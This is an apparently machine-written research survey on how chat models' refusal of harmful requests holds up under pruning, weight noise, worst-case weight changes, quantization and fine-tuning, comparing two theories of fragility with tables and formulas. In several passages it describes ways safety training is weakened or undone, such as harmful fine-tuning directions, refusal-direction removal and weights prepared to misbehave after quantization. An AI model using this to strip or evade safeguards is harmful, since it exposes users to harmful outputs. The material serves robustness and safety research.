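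There is too little data to test this idea. A different sentence could easily change the pattern, and the Llama result comes from only two disturbances. The Gemma comparison also compares different answers, since the base model did not name the capital. Confidence might explain much of the rest, because a small disturbance can more easily change an answer with a probability of 20% than one with a probability of 70%.

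The experiment is still a counterexample to the idea that post-training always makes a model more fragile. Its results also match Qin and colleagues' account of where the worst weak points come from. Switching off Llama's first feed-forward layer or Qwen's first attention layer was catastrophic in both the base and chat versions, and the size of the effect hardly differed between them.

### What ordinary pruning does to refusal

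People who prune a model to save memory choose weights without regard to refusal, so the effect on refusal depends on which weights they happen to remove. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, both general ability and safety declined noticeably. When they removed the weights that mattered least to refusal, accuracy held up and the model became slightly more resistant to one type of attack. Pruning can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and a result for one pruning method may not hold for another.

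In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested depth pruning, which removes whole layers. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing the layers that changed their input least. The models' safety scores, corrected for guessing, fell to between 29% and 64% of their original values. These scores count both refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones.

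Other abilities declined more. The models kept at most 7% of their original score on school maths problems and at most 5% on calling software tools correctly. On average, safety was the second most durable of the six abilities tested, behind following instructions.

This ranking contradicts the idea that refusal breaks first because developers add it late in training. It doesn't prove that refusal is robust, because the tests differ in difficulty. Solving a maths problem takes several correct steps in a row, while a reply counted as a refusal if any of 27 stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. A badly damaged model may still produce such a phrase.

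Whether the fragility is hidden depends partly on which abilities fail first. When Dhoka and colleagues removed just one of Llama's 16 layers, its maths score fell to 35% of the original, while every other ability kept at least 75% of its original score. Anyone who gave these pruned models a short maths test would have noticed the damage before relying on their refusals.

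## Random noise and worst-case changes to the weights

Pruning removes some weights, but many other changes to a released model, including the rounding errors of quantization, shift nearly all the weights a little. Researchers imitate such changes by adding random noise to every weight and checking what the model can still do. This is a reasonable test of accidental damage, but it can completely miss a weakness that lies in one direction of weight space.

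### A weakness that random tests miss

Two 100 × 100 matrices can have the same overall size but very different singular values. Suppose all 100 singular values are 1 in an even matrix, while a concentrated matrix has one of 8 and 99 of about 0.603. Their size can be measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Both norms are 10, because 100 × 1² = 100 and 8² + 99 × 0.603² is also about 100.

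A random input of length 1 has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length along each of the 100 input directions. Each matrix's squared singular values sum to 100, so the average squared length of the output is 100/100 = 1 for both matrices. The worst input points entirely along the direction with the largest singular value. It produces an output of length 1 from the even matrix and length 8 from the concentrated one.

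A tester would almost never find that input by chance, because fewer than one random input in a million would come out of the concentrated matrix with a length above 4. Half would come out shorter than about 0.8, so the concentrated matrix could even look more robust than the other.

Such a direction is harder to notice in a larger matrix because it accounts for less of the average squared output. Here it accounts for 64%. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and the same average amplification, a direction with a singular value of 8 would account for only 1.6%.

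The same arithmetic applies to changes in the weights. If damage grows with the square of the change's size, the damage from random noise depends on the average rate of growth over all directions. In a model with seven billion weights, a single direction with a rate a million times the average would contribute less than 0.1% of that average.

### From compressibility to sensitivity

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, proved a theorem about this kind of concentration. They call a matrix compressible if a few singular values make up most of the total, because someone could discard the rest and store a much smaller matrix. Suppose the k largest singular values make up all but a share ε of the total, and the smallest of those k is (1 − β) times the largest. For a matrix W with h rows and columns and Frobenius norm ‖W‖,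 the largest singular value σ₁ then satisfies

σ₁ ≤ [(1 − ε) / (1 − β)] × (√h / k) × ‖W‖

The proof starts from the k largest singular values, which add up to (1 − ε) times the total and are each at least (1 − β)σ₁. So k(1 − β)σ₁ is at most (1 − ε) times the total, and the total is at most √h times the Frobenius norm. With k = 1, the formula gives an upper limit on σ₁ of 1 for the even matrix, which is exact, and 11.8 for the concentrated one, where σ₁ is 8.

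The theorem gives an upper bound, so a higher limit allows greater sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it. For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' limits and correct for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. If these directions don't line up, one layer may amplify a disturbance that has little effect on the next layer's output.

Their experiments suggest that the effect is real. They trained image classifiers under varying pressure to become compressible, in some cases holding the Frobenius norm fixed, and then looked for small changes to the images that would cause errors. The more compressible networks were easier to fool, even when training had included such attacks. They were also more vulnerable to a single change that works on many images. Networks with a larger Frobenius norm but no added compressibility were also easier to fool, but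 they were not more vulnerable to a single change of this kind.

These were attacks on the inputs of image-recognition networks, so they don't show what happens when someone changes the weights of a chat model. The argument also depends on training concentrating the singular values, but He and Cao found that post-training multiplies nearly all of them by the same factor. That leaves ε and β unchanged and, with factors slightly below 1, slightly lowers the theorem's limit. The theorem therefore supports the claim that concentration can cause fragility, but not the claim that post-training causes it in this way.

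### Flat basins along random directions

In experiments, chat models have often kept refusing harmful requests with random noise added to their weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaling the change to the size of each layer's weights, and gave every altered copy 80 harmful requests. Copies close to the original refused about as often as it did, and the paper calls this region a "safety basin". Beyond it, refusal collapsed abruptly, though the models still wrote fluently.

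The basins differed in size and depth, although all four intact models complied with at most 2.5% of a larger set of 520 harmful requests. By a measure that averages safety over the surrounding region, Llama-3-8B was the most robust and Vicuna-7B the least. An ordinary refusal test would have shown little difference between them, but it would still have been somewhat informative, because the two Llama models also had the lowest compliance rates and Vicuna the highest.

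In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared how random changes to the weights affect safety and other abilities. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, school maths, programming and harmful requests. They added a random number with standard deviation α to each weight, then gradually increased α. An α of 0.001 typically changes a weight of 0.02 by about 5%.

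Qwen's safety score stayed at a perfect 1 up to an α of 0.001. Its scores for maths and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Programming fits the description of a flat basin less well:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but considerably narrower in Mistral. If post-training made refusal especially fragile, refusal should have been the first ability to fail in all three models, but in Llama and Qwen the programming basin was narrower than both. Chen and colleagues also found that easier tests tend to have wider basins, so the width for refusal may partly reflect how easy it is to decline a plainly harmful request.

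The edges look so sharp partly because of pass-or-fail scoring. When Chen and colleagues measured the probability of the right text instead, the curve was smooth. This also explains why Peng and colleagues found that refusal fails suddenly while general ability declines gradually. They scored refusal as pass or fail and general ability by probabilities.

Chen and colleagues argue that this scoring alone doesn't explain the basins, because noise often changed the wording of a reply without changing the answer. For example, one noisy copy of Qwen still refused to help with hacking but gave a different explanation from the original. This shows that many different replies count as refusals, but not how close the model was to complying.

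### Cliffs in the worst-case direction

Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the worst-case direction, meaning the weight change of a given length that did the most damage. In all three models, every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Such a direction is unsurprising because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a space with billions of dimensions can contain a few disastrous directions even when nearly all are safe. The same search also destroyed performance in maths and programming, so the weakness it found isn't peculiar to refusal. They didn't run the search on base models, which might degrade just as sharply.

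They report that a random change with an α of 0.003 moves Qwen's weights a total distance of about 251, and that the noisy copies still handled at least 90% of harmful requests safely. The base version of Qwen is only 26 away from the post-trained version, so someone could undo post-training completely with a move about a tenth as long as that random change. The width of a basin along random directions is therefore a poor guide to how far the model can safely move in a chosen direction.

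This weakens the argument by Chen and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's abilities as long as it stays within the basin. Their own measurements of fine-tuning directions show that distance isn't enough. They moved Qwen along the directions in which three different kinds of further training had taken it, scaling all of them to the same lengths as the random changes:

- Along the direction toward an official version of Qwen with more training, the basin looked much like the one for random noise.
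- Along the direction from training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, it was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while general knowledge, maths and programming held up.

A model in the last case would pass a test of general ability, and this case is much closer to hidden fragility than a sudden collapse in which the model loses all its abilities. *AsFT* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry, in which safety tolerated much larger changes to the weights along the line joining the models with and without safety training than along a harmful direction. That tolerance must have a limit, because moving all the way back along the line gives the model without safety training.

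A wide basin does give some protection against the worst case, but very little. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem about noisy classifiers to changes in the weights. Suppose copies of a model with random noise of standard deviation σ score p on a safety test that runs from 0 to 1. If someone moves the model a distance D in any direction at all and then adds the same kind of noise, the average score is at least

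Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and a move of 0.01 leaves only 0.02. The guarantee is therefore almost zero at distances far smaller than the 26 between the chat and base versions or the 251 of random noise. It also covers only copies with added noise, not the model developers would normally release.

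### An early comparison with a base model

Chen and colleagues write that pretraining creates a basin for general ability and post-training adds basins for abilities such as safety and maths. They tested only chat models, so they can't separate the effects of the two stages. An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), compared a base model, Llama-7B, with two post-trained models derived from it: Alpaca-7B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and Beaver-7B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences.

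Wang and colleagues added misspellings, swapped words and synonyms to 1,000 questions, and used a model trained to predict human preferences to score the answers for helpfulness. The scores fell by an average of 7.8% each for Llama and Alpaca and 11.0% for Beaver. They concluded that post-training reduces robustness, particularly the reinforcement learning stage.

The percentage drop in Beaver's score makes it look worse than it was. Its helpfulness score fell from 43.2 on the clean questions to 28.4 on the most heavily misspelled ones, but that was still higher than Llama's 22.6 on the clean ones.

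Post-training apparently made harmlessness less robust in one model family and more robust in another. Under the disturbances, harm scores improved by 0.9% for Llama-7B but worsened by 7.6% for Beaver. In the newer Llama 2 family, they worsened by 6.2% for the base model but by only 0.3% for the chat version of the same size.

Wang and colleagues also added noise to the weights of Llama, Alpaca and Beaver, but showed the results only as plots without numbers. They describe Llama's plot as the least flat and Beaver's as the flattest, which would mean that post-training made the model less sensitive to noise. But they present the plots as evidence that it became more sensitive, so the comparison is of little use for deciding between the two theories.

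### Noise and refusal in Llama-3

More recently, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured refusal itself in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added noise to the weights of the chat version of Llama-3-8B and, in separate tests, to its activations. Shahani and colleagues had already found in 2025 that noise in activations weakens refusal. *Aligned but Fragile* measured compliance in several ways. One used a classifier to judge whether a reply was actually harmful, and another counted every reply that didn't open with a refusal phrase as compliance.

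| Noise | Perplexity | Accuracy on standard tasks | Compliance, by classifier | Compliance, by missing refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Weak, in weights | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Medium, in weights | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Strong, in weights | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Strongest, in activations | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 56.0% |

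Liu and colleagues describe this as fragile safety. Compliance rose at every level of noise, but so did perplexity. Even the weakest noise raised perplexity to 1.26 times its original value, above the usual limit of about 1.15 for a compressed copy, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the damage. There may also be a flat basin below the weakest noise level tested, which these measurements would miss.

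The gap between the two compliance columns also grows as the noise gets stronger. At the strongest level, more than half of the replies lacked a refusal phrase, but the classifier judged fewer than a quarter harmful. Many of the replies that had no refusal phrase but weren't judged harmful may have been nonsense.

Random noise can even make a model more likely to refuse. Peng and colleagues found that prompts designed to get past the refusals of Llama-2 and Vicuna worked much less often after slight random changes to the weights. Such prompts are fragile too, because they exploit details of one particular set of weights.

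Liu and colleagues also gave Llama-3 another 100 steps of safety training and then repeated the noise tests. If optimizing refusal makes it fragile, this version should have lost more under noise. With strong noise in the weights, compliance by the classifier rose by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 before the extra training. By missing refusal phrases it rose by 7.3 points, compared with 15.0 before. With noise in the activations the results were mixed. The experiment covers one short additional round of training, but it is the kind of before-and-after comparison that the claim needs, and it gives no sign that extra safety training made refusal more fragile. (They then used a further method that scores noisy copies during training, a form of training for flatness.)

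### Longer pretraining can have the same effect

If another experiment found that a model became more sensitive to weight changes during post-training, the preference for safe or helpful behaviour would not be the only possible cause, because ordinary pretraining can also make a model more sensitive. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before post-training, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both received the same post-training, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on standard tests, which put it at the level of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

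They then pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning with the same settings had a similar effect. When the changes to the weights were small, the improvement from longer pretraining could outweigh the extra sensitivity, but when they were larger, the changed models eventually got worse as pretraining continued.

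Springer and colleagues explain this with a network of two linear layers that learns to copy a target matrix. It learns the target's singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest. If the layers have d rows and columns and each weight receives noise of standard deviation γ, learning a singular value s changes the expected error of the noisy network, in the ideal case, by

(2dγ² − s)s

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a singular value of 3 lowers the error by 7.5, and learning one of 1 lowers it by 0.5. Learning one of 0.4 would lower the error without noise, but with noise it raises the error by 0.04, because the benefit of learning such a small value is less than the damage noise can do.

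Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model might need longer training to show it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that basins widened as pretraining went on. A basin might widen early in pretraining and narrow much later, but neither group tested this.

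These experiments show that optimization can cause fragility even when the goal is only to predict web text. To attribute fragility to safety training, researchers therefore need a control model given the same amount of further training without safety content. The experiments measured general language ability, so they don't show that longer training weakens refusal.

### Valleys with a low pass

Canalization predicts a flat stretch followed by a steep drop. The basins that Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found match this shape, although pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates the steepness. The noise tests on Llama-3 fit the prediction less well, because even the weakest noise raised compliance. Canalization also predicts that more post-training makes refusal more robust, and the extra round of safety training is weak evidence for this.

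The cliffs and the harmful fine-tuning direction fit HOT's prediction that changes of equal size can have very different effects. But any network with billions of weights probably has some disastrous directions, whether or not anyone has optimized it for safety. To support HOT in particular, the cliffs would have to become steeper, or the disastrous directions more numerous, as post-training continues.

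Present evidence suggests that a chat model tolerates random noise in its weights but can fail under a small change in the worst direction, so both theories are partly right. Post-training may not be the source of the tolerance. The basins were small in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and nearly twice as wide in one with 32 billion as in one with 7 billion. This suggests that much of the tolerance comes from the spare capacity of large networks.

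## Quantization: what rounding the weights does to refusal

Chat models on phones and laptops have usually been quantized, so quantization is the most common change to these models that post-training did not prepare them for. A fixed rule determines each rounding error, so the errors are not random noise, but they are not worst-case changes either, because nobody searches for the rounding that does the most harm.

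### Rounding a group of weights

Take again a group of 64 weights that runs from −0.30 to 0.30, so that its sixteen levels lie 0.04 apart. Eight of the weights might look like this:

| Original | −0.300 | −0.127 | −0.035 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Error | 0 | −0.013 | +0.015 | +0.007 | +0.012 | +0.011 | −0.012 | 0 |

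Four bits are enough to record which of the 16 levels a weight is on. The file must also record where the levels lie, which takes two 16-bit numbers per group, or half a bit per weight. Each weight therefore takes 4.5 bits instead of 16.

Rounding changes each weight by at most half the distance between levels, which is 0.02 here. The distance between levels depends on the most extreme weights in the group. If one weight were 0.90, the levels would be 0.08 apart instead of 0.04, and the errors in the other weights would roughly double. Using 8 bits gives 256 levels instead of the 16 available with 4 bits, so the errors are about 17 times smaller. In two small chat models, Kaya measured a typical 4-bit error of about 9% of the size of the original weights.

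Nothing in this procedure refers to behaviour. The weight 0.048 moves up to 0.06 because that is the nearest level, whether or not the move makes refusals more likely. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, choose the rounded values with the help of sample text, but they have no particular reason to protect refusal if that text contains no harmful requests. (An attacker can also prepare a model's weights so that it behaves well until someone quantizes it, but ordinary rounding involves no such design.)

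### Audits that disagree

Audits of quantized chat models disagree about how much refusal changes and in which direction. Kadadekar found some of the largest losses. Of the 51 combinations of model and format tested, nine kept their quality while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ, although only 11 of the 51 did. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change in refusal was 57 points. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on laptops, refusal changed by at most 3 points in each of six models, but Kadadekar still rejected one of those six copies after further safety checks.

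*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 313 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found almost no change in behaviour. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies stayed the same in two models and fell by one to three percentage points in the other four.

The best method for one model can be the worst for another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 difficult questions to copies of two models and had a third model judge whether each reply was safe:

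| Method | Bits | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A 2-bit copy of Llama made with AQLM even gave safe replies more often than a 4-bit copy made with QuIP#. In a later version of this audit, which covers 66 quantized copies, no method is consistently the safest.

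*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every quantization method tested made models less safe, but its figures mix the effects of rounding with those of sampling settings and further training. With AWQ at 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 29.8% to 42.4%. Both figures come from sampling replies with unusually high randomness, and under ordinary settings the original model complied with only 0.3% of requests. The other three methods train the model further while compressing it. Even when this training used just ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit copies complied with 17% to 42% of requests. The training probably explains most of that rise, because the 8-bit copies, which have far smaller rounding errors, complied with 15% to 42%.

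Audits that pool 4-bit and 2-bit copies mix different kinds of damage. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues found that one kind leaves a model's computations intact but less precise, while the other makes them break down. They link the breakdown to the sudden loss of performance that usually comes at 2 bits. The human ratings that Kharinaev and colleagues collected for Llama fit this account. In the 2-bit QuIP# copy, unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish and repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Anyone who read a few dozen of that copy's replies would probably notice a problem.

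### Good quality with fewer refusals

The more worrying copies are those that still write well. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher than the original on a measure of how closely its answers matched reference answers, but its refusal rate fell by 62 points. Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. Each correlation rests on only a few copies per model, so any one of them could be due to chance. The nine copies that kept their quality but lost refusals are stronger evidence that a quality check can't replace a safety test.

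Perplexity isn't a reliable warning either. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded only the cache where a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the original. They attribute such losses to an overlap between the activations that carry refusal and the unusually large ones that a quantizer has to accommodate. If this is right, the damage depends on where refusal lies in a model, which a test on ordinary text would not show.

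Even a safety test can miss a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions on safe behaviour. One was a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. It scored 73.9%, the same as the intact model, but gave far more unsafe replies in conversation.

### How close the decision was

Whether rounding changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. Let the margin m be the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying, so that the model leans toward refusal when m is positive. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied decisions in 16 language models and proposed that quantization changes each margin roughly as

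m′ ≈ c·m + b

where c is usually below 1. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tested this rule on another model, reports that it predicted how many decisions flipped in all 16.

Shrinking a margin can't flip a decision by itself. If rounding scales a margin of 0.5 by c = 0.8 with no shift (b = 0), the margin becomes 0.4 and the model still refuses. With a shift of b = −0.5, the same margin becomes −0.1 and the model complies, while a margin of 5 only falls to 3.5. Shrinkage leaves many margins close to zero, where a small shift or random scatter can reverse the decision.

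The rule may not hold for every type of model. *Sirius-Tiamat* examined a small model that chooses between fixed options and found almost no shrinkage, with c at 1.01 for 4-bit rounding. Instead, the margins of its preferred options shifted down by 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with increasing scatter. The same rounding also flipped more decisions in a collection of public tests than in another set of questions. Much of this difference arose because 59% of the public test questions had a margin below 1, compared with only 4% of the other set. Two audits of the same quantized chat model could disagree for the same reason if one used blatant requests and the other borderline ones.

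*QuantiBias* (2026) makes a related argument for refusal. If rounding adds normally distributed scatter with standard deviation σ to every margin, a margin of m changes sign with probability Φ(−m/σ), the chance that the scatter outweighs the margin. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ:

| Margin | Chance of a flip, σ = 1 | Chance of a flip, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

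In the models *QuantiBias* tested, refusals of openly harmful requests survived lower precision, but biased answers to open-ended questions became more common. *QuantiBias* argues that the refusals survived because post-training directly reinforces them, which gives them wide margins. If so, this is closer to canalization than to HOT, because training protected refusal against a change that was not part of training.

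Scatter can also flip many decisions without changing the overall rate. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) quantized reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. In one model, 4-bit rounding reversed 3.99% of decisions but changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, because good and bad reversals almost cancelled out. Flips between refusing and complying can cancel out like this only if the original model complied with a fair number of requests. If it refused nearly every request, almost every flip is a lost refusal, so even unbiased scatter would look like a loss of safety.

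### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's November 2026 study includes matched perturbations, which an audit of ordinary quantized copies lacks. It covers the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have three or four billion weights each. Kaya chose the main tests before collecting the data for them and always compared replies to the same prompts.

The tests used two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests plus the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued from there. In the free start, it received one of 400 disguised harmful requests and wrote the whole reply itself. A larger language model judged whether each reply did what the user asked.

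In the forced start, the 8-bit control copies worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, and no model's compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 points. At 4 bits, two of the compliance rates changed by more than chance would explain:

| Model | Change in compliance, forced start | Change in compliance, free start |
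|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | **+6.2 points** | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | **−10.3 points** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

After quantization, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, but Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the disguised requests, down from 45.0%. For Llama, only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13.

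The quantized copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a trick, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. This suggests that the copy was responding more to the style of writing, not recognizing harm better. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Llama's larger shift came with less general damage. Rounding raised its prediction error by 0.038 nats per token, compared with 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B. In another 4-bit format, MXFP4, Qwen2.5-3B's prediction error rose even more, but its forced-start compliance stayed almost the same.

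The direction of these two shifts is more certain than their size. Kaya was the only person who labelled replies, and only for the forced start. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The human labels and the machine judge agreed on 78% to 90% of replies, but for two of the three models, chance-corrected agreement fell below the standard Kaya had set in advance. Many disagreements were over replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as they began to comply.

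Llama's drop of 10.3 points was measured only by machine judges. With a second judge, which classified replies as safe or unsafe, the drop was 7.2 points. Kaya had first noticed the effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points. On that set, Qwen3-4B had seemed to become 10 points more compliant, but the increase was only 3.8 points on the new prompts and could be chance. Llama's drop persisted on the new prompts, but three small models are too few to show how common such shifts are.

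### Mirrors, shuffles and noise

Kaya then tested the mirror copy, three copies with shuffled errors and three with random (Gaussian) noise, and also halved and doubled the real error. In the group of weights above, rounding raises the value from 0.048 to 0.060. From the same 0.048, the mirror copy lowers it to 0.036, a half-size error raises it to 0.054, and a double-size error raises it to 0.072.

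| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half-size error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

*Changes in compliance, in percentage points.*

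The six shuffled and Gaussian copies changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, so weight changes of this size don't generally make the models lose refusals. In both models, the mirror copy's estimate has the opposite sign from real rounding, although neither mirror result is significant by itself. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

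This conclusion does not mean that rounding errors are a special kind of error. Llama's shuffled and Gaussian copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a particular random error can also have a sizeable effect. The real rounding error might just be an unusually influential one, and six random copies are too few to rule this out.

Llama may also have a general tendency to refuse more under certain kinds of error. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 points in its shuffled copies, about half the real shift. MXFP4's errors in Llama barely resemble those of ordinary rounding (the cosine similarity is 0.07), yet they lowered compliance by 16.0 points. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift under ordinary rounding does not reverse when the errors are reversed.

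The quantization method also mattered. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant by 4.8 points but left Llama about the same, and Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model. Methods differ much less in how they damage performance on ordinary text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same passages. One method's errors may therefore predict which passages another will handle badly, but Kaya's results suggest that one method's effect on refusal is a poor predictor of another's.

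The half-size error shows most clearly that quality checks can miss a change in refusal. It made Llama comply 5.8 points less often but raised its prediction error by only 0.005 nats per token, which makes the correct token about 0.5% less probable. A perplexity test would almost certainly miss so small a difference. Looking inside the model didn't help much either, because copies whose behaviour had not changed could also move along the refusal direction.

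### A slope instead of a peak

Kaya scaled the real error from −1 (the mirror) through ½ and 1 to 2, which is close to the experiment that would distinguish canalization from HOT. Compliance followed a nearly straight line, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by about 7.2 in Llama. The effect began early and depended heavily on the pattern of the error, as HOT predicts, whereas canalization predicts a flat stretch and then sudden failure. However, sharp thresholds for single requests could still add up to such a line.

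HOT fits less well with rounding sometimes increasing refusal. A forester who has found the best arrangement of trees can only lose yield by moving one. Similarly, if post-training had maximized refusal alone, real rounding and its mirror should both have reduced it. In both models, one of the two seems to have increased refusals and the other to have reduced them, so refusal was not at a maximum. This makes sense if post-training balances refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Rounding may then have shifted that balance in Llama, making it refuse more requests of both kinds.

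If a small change to the weights affects refusal in proportion to how well it matches some sensitive pattern in them, random errors average out because they match that pattern and its reverse equally often. Refusal can therefore be quite sensitive to particular errors even though random errors of the same size cause no consistent loss.

That result holds only for errors of about this size, in tests where compliance had room to rise or fall. Liu and colleagues weakened refusal by adding random noise to a model's weights, but, as Kaya points out, they did not match the noise to a quantizer's error. Kaya also did not test the random copies on plain harmful requests without a forced start, which the original Qwen2.5-3B almost always refused. Real rounding raised compliance on those requests from 1.6% to 4.3%, and random errors might do the same because compliance had so little room to fall.

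None of this shows that post-training caused the sensitivity, because Kaya did not compare versions of a model with different amounts of post-training. *Silent Alarm* compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had additional safety training. Before each reply, Prosvirnin and colleagues measured how often words associated with compliance were more prominent in the model's activations for a harmful request than for a harmless one. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score from 0.50 to 0.55 in Qwen3-4B, but by less than 0.01 in the version with more safety training. HOT would predict the larger shift in the more heavily trained version. With only one pair of models, and no increase in harmful replies from either after rounding, this is weak evidence that extra safety training need not make a model more sensitive to quantization.

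## Further training: how trained behaviour is lost

When a company fine-tunes a released chat model on its own data, most of the weights move a little, as they do in quantization, but each step moves them in a direction that makes the new examples more probable. The model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if those examples are harmless.

### Harmless data and harmful replies

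Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose in every case:

| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
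|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The models were still good at ordinary tasks. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the topics where refusal weakened most. Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training might have covered these topics less thoroughly, but noted that the mix of topics in the pretraining text could also explain the difference. The first explanation would fit HOT, in which rare hazards get little protection.

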